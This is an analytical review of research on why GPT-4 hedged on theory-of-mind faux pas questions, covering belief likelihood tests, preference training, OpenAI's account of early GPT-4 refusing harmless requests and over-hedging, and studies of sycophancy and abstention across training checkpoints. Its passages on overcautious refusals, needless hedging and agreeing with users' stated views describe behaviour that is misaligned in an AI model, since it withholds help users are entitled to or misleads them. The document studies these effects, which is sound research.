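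Even a respondent with a very strict standard could have given a better answer than "It is unclear", such as "The story doesn't say, but she probably didn't know". That reply is accurate about the text and also gives the questioner the more likely answer. It fits the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that people in conversation expect each other to give as much information as the exchange calls for. The worked example above leaves it out and includes only a flat "no" and a hedge. A model that had worked out that Lisa probably didn't know could have said so at almost no risk, so a bare hedge is true but unhelpful.

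## The case that the hedging reflects a real weakness in social inference

The simplest explanation for GPT-4's bare hedges is that it failed to infer that Lisa probably didn't know. Anyone who takes this view needs another explanation for the perfect score under the likelihood wording, such as a bias or a hint in the question.

Several of the sceptics' arguments come from the second of the article's three referees, a theory-of-mind expert who advised Nature Human Behaviour against publication in both rounds of review.

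### An answer key that never varies

The correct answer to the belief question in the faux pas test is always "no", so a model that always says "no" gets full marks without understanding any of the stories. The second referee asked for items whose correct answer is sometimes yes and sometimes no. LLaMA2-70B's results gave grounds for this concern, because it was the weakest model on the other tests but answered every faux pas belief question correctly in all but one of its fifteen runs.

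Strachan and colleagues responded with the belief likelihood test. They wrote six new stories, each in three versions that differ only in the speaker's remark. In one story, Michael was an awkward boy who wrote poetry at school and has since grown confident. At a reunion he meets Amanda, who was in his English class.

- **Faux pas:** Amanda describes an awkward boy from her English class who wrote poetry, and hopes he isn't there tonight.
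- **Neutral:** she asks where the bar is.
- **Knowledge implied:** she asks, "Do you still write poetry?"

Respondents then judge whether it is more likely that Amanda knew she was talking to her old classmate or that she didn't. Each model answered every item fifteen times, each time in a new chat, which gives 90 answers per version. A new sample of 900 people answered one item each.

A model with a fixed bias should give much the same answers to all three versions. A model that uses the remark should answer "didn't know" more often for the faux pas version than for the neutral one, and "knew" more often when the remark implies knowledge. The team compared the mixes of answers with chi-square tests. Chi-square grows with the number of answers, and people gave more answers than the models did, so the table also includes Cramér's V, which is the square root of chi-square divided by the number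 of answers compared. V is 0 when two versions drew the same mix of answers and 1 when they drew no answers in common.

| Respondents | Faux pas against neutral: chi-square (V) | Knowledge implied against neutral: chi-square (V) | "Unsure" answers: faux pas, neutral, knowledge implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56.2 (0.30) | 143 (0.49) | 11 of 303, 28 of 303, 0 of 298 |
| GPT-4 | 109 (0.78) | 18.1 (0.32) | 6, 42 and 17 of 90 |
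| GPT-3.5 | 8.4 (0.22) | 21.5 (0.35) | None |
| LLaMA2-70B | 20.2 (0.33) | 1.8 (0.10) | None |

People and both GPT models shifted in the expected direction each time, and every shift was statistically significant. GPT-4 also had no general leaning towards "didn't know". On the neutral stories it answered "knew" or "didn't know" 48 times, and most of those answers must have been "knew". With 90 answers per version, chi-square is the sum of (x − y)²/(x + y) over the three kinds of answer, where x and y are the counts in the two versions. If the 48 answers had split evenly, chi-square could have been at most about 84, but it was 109.

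LLaMA2-70B distinguished the faux pas stories from the neutral ones, but its answers did not reliably differ between the version where Amanda asked for the bar and the one where she asked Michael about his poetry. That makes its faux pas score suspect, because a model biased towards attributing ignorance would get full marks on a test where ignorance is always the right answer. The score is also suspect because the model answered the opening question by saying that someone had said something they should not have in every version of every story, including the one where Sophie only mentions her broken alarm clock. GPT-3.5 gave that answer for 71% of neutral stories and GPT-4 for about 15%, close to the human figure of 19%.

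Still, the article's abstract goes too far in calling LLaMA2's superiority "illusory". The Bayes factor for a shift in the model's responses was 0.56, so the data favored no shift by less than two to one. A larger sample might have found a small shift.

The test rules out the simple bias for GPT-4, but it has gaps. None of the eighteen items has a speaker who is rude on purpose, so a model could do well with the crude rule that a speaker who makes a hurtful remark didn't know, and one who makes a friendly remark about the same subject did. That rule would fail on a story in which Jill's rival helps her choose the curtains and then calls them horrible. Timing is also a problem, because the team collected these answers in October and November 2023, about six months after GPT-4's original faux pas answers, and ChatGPT had been changing in the meantime.

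The result hardest to reconcile with the hyperconservatism hypothesis is GPT-4's 17 "unsure" answers on the stories that imply knowledge, where none of 298 people was unsure. A high threshold for answering "yes" outright can't explain them, because GPT-4 was asked only which possibility was more likely. Either GPT-4 judged the evidence balanced where people found it clear, which would be a weakness of inference, or it judged one possibility more likely but didn't say so, in which case the likelihood wording doesn't remove caution as completely as assumed in the argument.

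Some of GPT-4's 17 unsure answers may be reasonable. In one story, Laura has painted a portrait of Olivia, and Olivia's son tells Laura that he would love a portrait of himself. His remark hints that he knows Laura painted his mother's portrait, but he could easily say it without knowing. The question "Do you still write poetry?" is much stronger evidence of what the speaker knows. A breakdown by story would show whether GPT-4 was unsure mainly where the hint was weak.

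### Tests the models have seen before

The second referee's broader complaint was about familiar tests. If a model's training data contain thousands of copies of "241 * 3728 = 898448", giving that answer doesn't show that it can multiply. To find out, one has to give it a problem it hasn't seen. The referee wanted altered versions of the false belief test that a model couldn't pass by matching patterns.

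In their supplement, Strachan and colleagues report testing four such changes on both models and people. Both GPT models failed when the containers were transparent, when the object was on a container instead of inside it, and when someone told the absent character about the move. People also failed the first two, so those failures are weak evidence of a difference between models and people. In the third, Mia texts Lucy that she is going to move the orange juice to the fridge, and Lucy believes her. This failure is stronger evidence because people usually understood that Lucy would look in the fridge, and the GPT models did not.

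Even this item has a flaw, because the story also says that Lucy "doesn't know what happened in the kitchen when she was away", which is hard to reconcile with the text message. The researchers added that the altered stories test knowledge of physical things such as transparency. The referee answered that the standard story does too, because the reader has to know that Lucy can't see through walls. The referee also thought the team had dismissed the human failures without asking whether people and models made the same kind of mistake.

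These failures make it more plausible that GPT-4 has a weakness in reasoning about beliefs. But they don't show that this weakness caused its hedges about Lisa, because in these cases it gave wrong answers instead of saying the matter was unclear.

### Whether the likelihood question gives the answer away

The likelihood wording puts the right answer in the question, and recognising an answer is easier than producing one.

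The referee had asked GPT-4 a likelihood question without any story: "is it more likely that Joe knew that Mike was in the cubicles?" GPT-4 nearly always answered yes. But a misprint in the manuscript had cut off "or did not know", so the result doesn't apply to the full question, which "yes" doesn't answer. The suspicion that the wording helps doesn't depend on the misprint, though.

The GPT models often gave reasons for their answers under the likelihood wording, and the team sorted the correct answers by the kind of reason.

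| Kind of answer | Example, paraphrased from the supplement |
|---|---|
| Full explanation | Had Alice realised that Emma hadn't heard the competition results, she would have been more careful. |
| Event explanation | Becky probably didn't know that Simon was ill, because she came to class after the announcement. |
| No explanation | Richard probably didn't remember who gave him the aeroplane, since his remark was unappreciative. |
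| Circular explanation | Lisa probably didn't know the curtains were new, because she spoke without realising that Jill had just bought them. |

Full explanations were rare. Event explanations were more common, but the most frequent elaboration from both GPT models was circular. Strachan and colleagues write that the models' successes "did not all follow from correct inference".

Circular reasons are only weak evidence that the models took "did not know" from the question and then justified it. A model doing that would be expected to give a circular reason, but these models gave their answers first, so their reasons may not reflect what produced the answers. They also gave the reasons without being asked. People might often give circular reasons too, since "She said it because she didn't realise" is an ordinary thing to say about a friend's blunder, but no people took this version of the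 test, so their rate is unknown.

The belief likelihood test gives a better reply. Its question named both possibilities in all three versions, so the wording alone could at most have supplied the two candidates, without indicating which to choose. GPT-4's choices still changed with the remark.

GPT-4 might still recognize the speaker's ignorance as the likelier explanation but not suggest it unprompted. The follow-up prompt about the most likely explanation could have tested this, but the team never had to use it with GPT-4. The adult faux pas test includes an open-ended question about why the speaker made the remark, and GPT-4 scored 92% on that test, against 95% for neurotypical adults, according to Holl-Etten and colleagues. The score covers several questions per story, but a model that could never give that explanation unprompted would be unlikely to score so high.

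### Why GPT-4 did not hedge on everything

Strachan and colleagues addressed the objection that a generally cautious model should fail the hinting test too. They replied that speculation is appropriate when interpreting a hint, whereas the belief question requires the model to commit to an answer. If that is right, GPT-4 should hedge on other yes-or-no questions that go beyond the text.

Neither the yes-or-no form of a question nor the need for outside knowledge is enough to make GPT-4 hedge. The irony test was already evidence of this, and the faux pas stories add more. Their opening question is whether someone "said something that they should not have said", which calls for a yes or no and depends on manners that the story never spells out. In the belief likelihood test, GPT-4 answered "yes" for every faux pas story and only occasionally for the others.

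Asking what someone knew is not enough to make GPT-4 fail either. For *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) used language models to generate 3,600 short stories and kept the 1,147 that all three human annotators approved. In one story, Mary picks up a can of Pringles that has mouldy chips in it and walks to the supermarket cashier. The model is asked whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould. GPT-4 answered such questions correctly 96.6% of the time, although the stories never mention what the character knows. This agrees with the hyperconservatism hypothesis, because the word "likely" lets the model answer without being certain, as the likelihood wording does. However, the characters are always unaware, so a model biased towards answering that people don't know things would also score well.

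GPT-3.5 scored only 36.5% on the same questions, where guessing would give 50%. It usually answered that people like Mary were aware of things they had no way of seeing. Caution can't explain these errors, and they are a reason to doubt that GPT-3.5's hedges on the faux pas test always hid a correct inference.

GPT-4's caution, then, is narrower than the team's reply suggests. It shows up when a flat "yes" or "no" would assert what another person knew. Perhaps training made the model wary of such claims. A sceptic can argue instead that the inference about Lisa is of a harder kind. Mary can't see into a sealed can, so her situation shows that she doesn't know about the mould. Nothing in Lisa's situation shows that she doesn't know about the curtains, so the reader has to infer it from her remark.

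Some faux pas stories are more like Mary's, such as the one in which Becky comes to class after the announcement about Simon. If most of the few stories that GPT-4 always answered correctly are like this, that would considerably strengthen the sceptic's explanation. The team has published every response, so researchers can check this without a new experiment.

### Reasoning from beliefs to actions and back

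The Bayes calculation about the curtains worked backwards in this way, from how likely the remark was in each case to how likely it was that Lisa didn't know. Anyone who reasons like this has to keep the two kinds of judgement consistent. A reader who thinks a best friend would never insult curtains she knew were new must also take the insult as evidence that Lisa didn't know.

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, looked for this kind of fit in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024. They invented a simple world in which a character called Jason stands beside a closed box, about fifty steps from a covered basket. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. They varied what Jason believed about the contents, which fruit he liked and what the containers really held. For each of the 243 combinations, they asked GPT-4o which container he would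 open.

GPT-4o did well. Its predictions agreed best with a rule-based model that weighs beliefs, desires and effort as a sensible person would. They agreed less well with simpler models, including one that always chose the nearer box, even though the nearer box was the right prediction in 85% of cases.

The researchers then changed the setting but kept the logic. The character is now at a film festival, choosing between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90, and action and romance replace apples and oranges. Every situation has an exact counterpart in the original setting, so a model with a general understanding of how beliefs and desires lead to actions should make matching predictions in both. The correlation between the two sets of predictions was only 0.48.

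Muchovej and colleagues also ran the task backwards, telling GPT-4o what the character did and asking what he believed or wanted. Its inferences about beliefs matched fairly well across the two worlds (a correlation of 0.78), but those about desires hardly matched at all (0.18). Finally, they tested whether GPT-4o would predict the original action from the beliefs and desires it had inferred. The match fell short of what they expected from a single consistent theory, and they concluded that GPT-4o has no theory of mind in that sense.

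That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The researchers tested only GPT-4o and compared it with a set of rules, not with people doing both tasks. People might not be fully consistent either, since someone who dislikes crossing a room may not mind waiting for a better film. GPT-4o was also most consistent about beliefs, and the faux pas question is about beliefs. The experiment does show that human-like answers in one setting can come without a model of minds that carries over to another, so fifteen correct answers about faux pas are limited evidence of such a model.

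### Using an inference without being asked

Even if GPT-4 infers what Lisa knew whenever the question has the right form, one can still object that theory of mind involves more than answering questions. Hu and colleagues discuss a call for "spontaneous" theory of mind in language models, meaning behaviour that takes account of minds without a cue. People do this constantly, as Jill does when she works out what Lisa knew without being asked.

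An early example of the gap is the suit story, in which GPT-4 could tell where Owen would look but often failed to choose him as the person to help. Zhou and colleagues also gave GPT-4 twenty faux pas stories and asked which character it would give emotional support. It chose correctly 31% of the time. Asking it to reason step by step raised the score to 39%, and worked examples raised it to 41%. The score rose to 76% with a prompt that made GPT-4 first predict the difficulties each character might face and then consider whom it could help. GPT-4 could evidently use the stories much better than it did by default, but it needed a prompt that told it what to consider.

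Gu and colleagues found a similar gap with a much larger set of stories, and the 2026 version of their paper includes newer models. They first ask whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, then whether she will pay for the chips or report them. Finally, they reveal that she paid and ask whether that was reasonable. A model that guessed would score 50% on each question.

| Model | What the character knows | What the character will do | Whether the action was reasonable |
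|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.6% | 63.0% | 19.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

GPT-4 correctly identified what Mary knew but usually judged her as if she had known about the mould. Its score of 19.5% on these judgements is far below chance, so the errors are systematic, and caution does not explain them. GPT-5, from 2025, did little better than GPT-4 at predicting behaviour.

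Reminding a model of its own answer about what the character knew often helped. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement. OpenAI's GPT-4o also improved, but reached only 42.2% on judgement.

In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested three fairly small models, including Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which identified what the character knew 99.4% of the time but predicted behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. A reminder raised the second figure to 63.2%. Saxena and colleagues point out that improvement with help shows that the usual test understates what a model can achieve, but not that the model already had everything it needed. Continued failure doesn't prove that the ability is missing either, since a different kind of help might work.

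One result makes the gains look less like understanding. Giving Llama solved examples from related stories raised its accuracy at predicting behaviour to 66.0%, but lowered its accuracy at judging whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%. If the gain had come from understanding that Mary was unaware of the mould, both scores should have risen.

This is good evidence of a real weakness in social reasoning, but it doesn't explain the faux pas hedges well. The belief question directly tests whether a model can infer what someone knew. These models did best at that step and struggled when they had to use the answer. Even if GPT-4 deserved full marks for inferring that Lisa didn't know about the curtains, it might still be unable to predict what she would do next or judge her fairly for what she had said.

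## Whether preference training causes the hedging

If GPT-4 could infer that Lisa probably didn't know, its training is the obvious explanation for its hedging. Strachan and colleagues suggest that the caution may come from steps OpenAI took to stop its models making things up and to keep users from relying on them too much. In the reviews that Nature Human Behaviour published, the third referee of their article was more certain and blamed "safety fine-tuning" for the faux pas result. The researchers agreed that GPT-4 was too conservative, but they did not test why.

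These are two different explanations, since safety training would affect a question about curtains only if caution about harmful requests spread to harmless ones.

### When preference training would produce hedges

Preference training has no built-in bias towards caution. It makes a reply more common if the scorer rates it above the alternatives. Let r_h be the reward model's score for "It is unclear" and r_n its score for "No", and let P₀ stand for the probabilities before this stage of training. In the usual form of RLHF, developers maximise the average score minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the starting model. The ideal result is

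P(hedge) / P(no) = [P₀(hedge) / P₀(no)] × exp((r_h − r_n) / β)

Suppose the starting model hedges once for every four "no" answers. If the hedge scores 3β higher than "no", training multiplies these odds by e³, or about 20, and the model hedges five times for every "no". If the hedge scores 3β lower, the model hedges once for every 80 "no" answers. Real training only approximates this, but the direction of the change depends on which reply scores higher. Whether preference training causes the hedging therefore depends largely on whether OpenAI's raters and reward models scored "It is unclear" above "No" on questions like the one about Lisa.

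### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives no such scores and leaves out most details of the training. OpenAI lists "hedging language within the model" among its measures against over-reliance, so some of the hedging was deliberate. It also writes that GPT-4 "still displays a tendency to hedge" and that this may increase over-reliance, because users can come to trust a model that seems careful.

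After RLHF, an early version of GPT-4 was overly cautious in some ways, "refusing innocuous requests and excessively hedging". OpenAI traces unwanted behaviour of this kind to gaps in the instructions it gave the people who rated replies. This is the most direct evidence that preference training causes hedging, since the developer saw the hedging and refusals in its own model after that training. But OpenAI doesn't say how often the model hedged or whether the base model hedged less, and it doesn't mention questions about what characters know.

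OpenAI then tried to correct the overcaution. It used a GPT-4 classifier to sort replies into refusals in the right style, evasive refusals, replies with disallowed content, and safe answers. The model earned extra reward for not refusing requests known to be safe. For example, the early version declined to say where to find cheap cigarettes, while a later one suggested several places. This correction probably did little to reduce hedging on the faux pas test. "It is unclear from the story whether Lisa knew" is not a refusal and contains nothing harmful, so the classifier would presumably have put it in the same category as "No".

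The training against made-up statements is a more likely cause. To reduce made-up details in answers about a supplied text, OpenAI generated comparisons for the reward model as follows:

1. GPT-4 answers a prompt.
2. GPT-4 receives the prompt and the answer, and lists anything in the answer that is made up.
3. If it lists something, GPT-4 rewrites the answer without it.
4. GPT-4 checks the new answer. If that is clean, the two answers become a training pair, with the rewritten one as the better answer. If not, the process repeats, up to five times.

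Suppose the prompt were the curtains story and the first answer were "No, Lisa didn't know the curtains were new." The check in step 2 might flag this answer because the story never states it, and the obvious rewrite is "The story doesn't say whether Lisa knew." A reward model trained on many such pairs would score the hedge above the answer the test counts as correct. This would also explain why GPT-4's hedges mention what the story leaves out rather than safety or policy. But the example is invented, and OpenAI doesn't reveal whether its training prompts included questions about characters' knowledge.

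A comparison with GPT-3.5 counts mildly against this explanation. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on its internal tests of factual accuracy. If training against made-up statements were the main cause of the hedging, GPT-4 should hedge more than GPT-3.5, but it hedged less on the belief question. The comparison is far from decisive, because GPT-4's better accuracy may come from broader knowledge, and a weaker model's hedging may reflect real uncertainty.

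### GPT-4's growing reluctance to give opinions

Strachan and colleagues also describe their result as consistent with evidence that GPT models have become more reluctant to answer opinion questions. That evidence comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 1,506 multiple-choice questions from public opinion polls. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of them in March but 22.1% in June. When asked in June about the future importance of the United States in the world, for instance, it replied that as an AI it had no personal opinions.

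The timing doesn't fit the argument. Strachan's team collected its original faux pas answers in April, between the two versions, when ChatGPT was probably still running something close to the March version. That version answered nearly every opinion question, yet GPT-4 was already hedging about Lisa. GPT-3.5 fits even less well, because it answered almost all the opinion questions in both months but hedged more than GPT-4 on the faux pas test.

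The polls also asked for the model's own opinions, and declining to give one is a refusal, not a hedged answer. Caution may not fully explain the drop, because Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions in general, and their poll questions included an instruction to pick the best single option.

Another of their tests gives some support to the referee who blamed safety training. In March, GPT-4 answered 21% of 100 sensitive questions that a model should not answer directly, and GPT-3.5 answered 2%. GPT-3.5, the stricter model, also hedged more on the faux pas test. This could easily be a coincidence, because the comparison covers only two models and they differ in many other ways.

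Their findings are more useful for interpreting the belief likelihood test, which Strachan's team ran that autumn. In the spring, GPT-4 was never unsure under the likelihood wording, but in the autumn it was sometimes unsure even about faux pas stories. The stories were new and may have been less clear. But GPT-4 may also have become more cautious over the summer. If so, some of its unsure answers about remarks that implied knowledge may reflect an update to ChatGPT rather than a failure to understand the remark.

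### Preference training can also discourage hedging

LLaMA2-70B is the clearest evidence against a simple link between preference training and hedging. The team tested its chat version, which Meta had also tuned with RLHF, and it was never unsure in the belief likelihood test. GPT-3.5, another preference-trained model, was never unsure there either. So preference training doesn't always make a model hedge, though OpenAI's version of it might still have caused hedging.

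Some preference training reduces hedging. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked models to indicate their confidence and compared how often they used expressions of certainty, such as "I'm sure", and of uncertainty, such as "maybe". They tested three relatives of GPT-3 (a base model, an instruction-tuned model and one trained with RLHF), as well as the LLaMA-2 base models and their RLHF-trained chat versions. The base and instruction-tuned models expressed uncertainty more often than certainty, while the RLHF models expressed certainty more often.

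They then tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project on questions about capital cities. Replies that began plainly, as in "The answer is", scored 4.03 on average, those that began with an expression of certainty scored 0.82, and those that began with an expression of uncertainty scored −1.86. For a reward model like this, r_h − r_n in the formula above would be strongly negative, and training a language model on its scores would make the language model sound surer.

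The human ratings used to train that reward model show the same tendency, but only slightly. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of the replies that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also a little more common in rejected replies, so Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty rather than in favour of certainty.

These results don't apply directly to the faux pas test. "I think it's Nouakchott" contains an uncertainty marker but still commits to an answer, so a reward model could penalise it and still reward "The story doesn't say". The capital of Mauritania also has one right answer that anyone can look up, which gives a rater good reason to prefer a reply that simply states it, but nobody can look up a fact that a story leaves unstated. The same developer could reward confidence on questions like the one about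 Mauritania and caution on questions about unstated facts in a story, and OpenAI's method for removing made-up details seems likely to have rewarded that caution.

### What changes at each stage of training

Some developers publish a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, after each stage of training, so researchers can see when a habit appears. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline to answer questions that have no good answer, tested the checkpoints of Tülu 3, a series of openly published models built on Meta's Llama 3.1. The series goes from the base model through instruction tuning and preference training to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the final answer is right.

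On most kinds of question, the models became better at declining to answer during instruction tuning and preference training, which gives some support to the idea that post-training teaches caution. But they became worse at declining when the context left out something needed for the answer, with a sharp drop during instruction tuning. These questions are the closest to the belief question, at least for anyone who thinks the curtains story leaves the matter open. The researchers suggest including more such questions in instruction tuning, so they evidently see the content of the training data as part of the problem.

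*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) isolates the preference stage more clearly. In all four open training recipes it examined, preference training made models more overconfident on multiple-choice questions than they had been after instruction tuning, by an average of 9.3 percentage points. Accuracy hardly changed, so the models had become surer of their answers without being right more often. Something similar may have happened to GPT-4, since OpenAI reports that the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on a set of exam questions and that post-training weakened the match.

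This complicates the hyperconservatism hypothesis, in which the model's probability p that Lisa didn't know falls short of its threshold t for saying so. If preference training often raises a model's confidence, it could raise both p and t, and whether hedging increases would then depend on which rises more. The model also may not have a fixed threshold like t. When eight open models were told to answer only if they were at least 90% confident, rather than 50%, their abstention rates changed by less than five percentage points. Two of them could apply such a threshold to a probability stated in the question, but not when deciding whether to give their own answers. A model like that may hedge because a question resembles ones where hedging was rewarded, without comparing its confidence with a threshold.

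### Whether newer models still hedge

Faux pas results for models released in 2025 or 2026 are hard to find, so it is unclear whether newer models still hedge. Even the study that Holl-Etten and colleagues published in 2026 uses answers they collected from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in November 2023.

In that study, the team adjusted its prompts because the models in pilot tests usually answered inaccurately and offered several possibilities. GPT-4's near-human score may therefore come from the prompts, or from the different scoring of the adult test, so it isn't clear evidence that the hedging had already faded. If a few instructions did reduce the hedging, it is unlikely to be a fixed limit on what the model can infer. GPT-5's results on the mouldy chips and similar stories don't show whether the hedging has faded either, because those questions use the word "likely".

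Newer models may hedge less. *AbstentionBench* found that models became worse at declining to answer after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method that developers now use widely to train models to reason. The program that checks answers gives no credit for "It is unclear", so an unsure model does better by guessing. But developers can reward admissions of uncertainty at other stages of training, and a habit of guessing learned on mathematics problems may not extend to the stories in theory-of-mind tests.

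### The comparison that is missing

The second referee asked Strachan's team to compare a wider range of models by training, by size and by "RLHF yes-or-no". The team agreed and added LLaMA2-Chat in three sizes. This allowed a comparison by size but not between models with and without RLHF, because all three were chat models. The base versions of LLaMA-2 were available at the time, and Zhou and colleagues used them in 2023 to compare expressions of certainty.

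Running the faux pas stories on every checkpoint of one open model would fill much of this gap. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) names three suitable series (OLMo 3.1 32B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B), each with checkpoints for the base model, instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The paper also shows that comparing checkpoints works for another habit, agreeing with a view the user has stated. Post-training made models more likely to do this, and in OLMo 3.1 32B the preference stage alone raised the effect from 19 to 42 points.

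To test for hedging, the researchers would need new stories in three versions, as in the belief likelihood test. Each checkpoint would answer both "Did Lisa know?" and the likelihood wording. Raters who don't know which checkpoint wrote a reply would then label each reply right, hedged, refused or wrong. The main explanations predict different results.

| Source of the hedging | Hedges on "Did Lisa know?" | Answers to the likelihood wording |
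|---|---|---|
| Preference training | Jump after the preference stage | Follow the story before and after |
| Instruction tuning | Jump after instruction tuning | Follow the story before and after |
| The text the base model learned from | Common from the start | Follow the story throughout |
| Failure to infer | Common wherever the likelihood answers are poor | Barely change between versions of a story |

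The base model is harder to test because it may continue the story instead of answering. Researchers can first show it a few solved examples, including one each of "yes", "no" and "the story doesn't say". Because these examples signal that hedging is allowed, every checkpoint would need the same ones. Researchers could also offer the three replies as lettered choices, shuffle the letters, and compare the probabilities the model gives them. The change in the logarithm of P(hedge)/P(no) across the preference stage would then roughly estimate (r_h − r_n)/β, the quantity in dispute.

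Even a clear jump in hedging between training stages would need careful interpretation, because each stage changes both the training method and the data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows 13 checkpoints from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 base model, including some that went straight to reinforcement learning without instruction tuning or preference training. The instruction-tuning data for OLMo 3's chat version include material from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. If hedging appeared after instruction tuning, OLMo might have copied it from GPT-4, and preference training could still have caused it in GPT-4.

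Researchers could avoid this problem by changing the preference data directly. They could run the preference stage twice from the same instruction-tuned checkpoint, once with all the comparisons and once without those in which the preferred reply hedges and the rejected one commits to an answer. If the first model hedged about Lisa and the second did not, those comparisons would be the cause.

An open model might not hedge at all, but that would be weak evidence about GPT-4. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* had the same limitation. Recent leading models resisted being swayed by a "right?" at the end of a question, but no stage of any open series did, and the paper concludes that the leading models may have had a training step that the open ones lack. GPT-4's hedging could likewise come from a step that OpenAI never published. OpenAI could find out by giving the faux pas stories to GPT-4's base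 model, the early version that hedged too much, and the released version.

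## Whether base models hold social knowledge that tuned models do not show

If OpenAI's tuning made GPT-4 hedge about Lisa, the base model might do better on the belief question. OpenAI has published no such comparison. But the developers of many open models release both base and tuned versions, and researchers have tested such pairs on questions about what story characters believe.

Comparing written replies would be unfair to both models, because the base model may not answer at all and the tuned model may hedge. On a better test, which allows neither, the base model should score higher if tuning damages what a model has learned about people. The two should score about the same if tuning only adds a habit of hedging. If the tuned model scored higher, that would suggest the base model has no extra knowledge to uncover, although hedging in written replies could still hide inferences that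 the tuned model makes.

### Comparing two fixed completions

To exclude hedging, a researcher gives the model a story and the beginning of a last sentence, then compares the probabilities of two possible next words. For Maxi's chocolate, the sentence could begin "Maxi thinks the chocolate is in the", with "blue" and "green" as the completions. The more probable word counts as the model's answer. Researchers often express the result as log odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Here it is positive when "blue" is more probable and negative when "green" is.

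Suppose a base model and its tuned version give these invented probabilities:

| Model | "blue" | "green" | Anything else | Log odds | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.41 | Right |
| Tuned | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 1.10 | Right |

The tuned model gives most of its probability to other responses, perhaps a remark that the answer isn't in the story. It would probably hedge if it could write freely. It still counts as right in the comparison, and by a wider margin than the base model, because it makes "blue" three times as likely as "green".

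This also answers part of the objection that post-training changes a model's probabilities as well as its replies. If a habit of hedging takes the same fraction h from both words, their ratio stays the same:

(1 − h)P(blue) / (1 − h)P(green) = P(blue) / P(green)

A habit that affects one answer word more than the other would still distort the result. On the faux pas test's belief question, for example, training against unsupported statements might lower the probability of "No" more than that of "Yes". False belief tests are fairly safe from this because naming one cupboard is as strong a claim as naming the other.

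The ratio also does not show how much probability the two words get in total. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) measured this total on problems involving numbers and found that tuned models usually gave the relevant words more probability than their base versions did. If a base model gives the two words only 1% between them, its preference for one of them may mean little.

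### Tuned models' gains on false belief tests

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, compared completions for 17 open-weight models from six families. They used 192 items from an earlier study, consisting of 12 stories in 16 versions each. In one story, Ed leaves his keys in the hall and Seana moves them to the study. Ed is in the bathroom during the move in the false belief versions and watches it in the true belief versions.

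The last sentence either names a belief ("Ed thinks the keys are in the") or only an action ("Ed goes to get the keys from the"). The versions also vary the order in which the story mentions the two places, so a model gains nothing by always choosing the one mentioned last. Unlike the faux pas test, this test also guards against a model that treats every character as mistaken, because half of the characters saw the move.

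Tuned models did better overall. The log odds of a correct answer were an estimated 0.33 higher for instruction-tuned models than for base models (95% credible interval 0.07 to 0.57), and 0.74 higher than for base models when models had further training to reason before answering (0.10 to 1.39). For a base model that gets 60% of items right, these increases would raise accuracy to about 68% and 76%, respectively.

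But the effect of tuning depended on the kind of item. Base models were weak on false belief items that ended in an action, and instruction tuning partly corrected this weakness (0.37). Reasoning training made it worse (−1.09) and also lowered performance on true belief items (−0.93).

The regression lets the effect of tuning vary with the kind of item. If the team kept its software's default settings, 0.33 and 0.74 are the gains on false belief items with "thinks" rather than overall gains, and the other figures are adjustments to them. In that case, reasoning models would do worse than base models on false belief items ending in an action (0.74 − 1.09 = −0.35) and on true belief items with "thinks" (0.74 − 0.93 = −0.19).

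The word "thinks" has this effect because it suggests that the speaker has doubts. Someone who knows that the keys are in the hall would normally say that Ed knows they are there, not that he thinks so. A model that has learned this pattern will lean towards the place where the keys are not. That answer is right if Ed missed the move and wrong if he watched it, and the model can give it without tracking what Ed saw.

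Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested this explanation by changing one tuned model's internal activity. They measured how the activity differed between sentences with "thinks" and sentences with an action, then added that difference to the model's activity while it processed other stories. On action sentences, accuracy rose for false beliefs and fell for true ones, as the explanation predicts.

### What OLMo 2 learns before tuning

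The team also followed OLMo 2, a series of models whose developers publish the training data and checkpoints. A search of the data found none of the 192 items. The table gives the accuracy of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters at the end of pretraining, before any tuning for chat.

| Kind of item | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, action | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| False belief, "thinks" | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
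| True belief, action | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| True belief, "thinks" | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |

The 13B base model was almost perfect on false belief items that used "thinks". But when the character had watched the move, it was wrong on about four out of five items with the same verb. It averaged 64% over the four kinds of item, where guessing would give 50%. Much of its apparent social knowledge is a tendency to assume that characters are mistaken. LLaMA2-70B's near-perfect faux pas scores raised suspicion of a similar bias.

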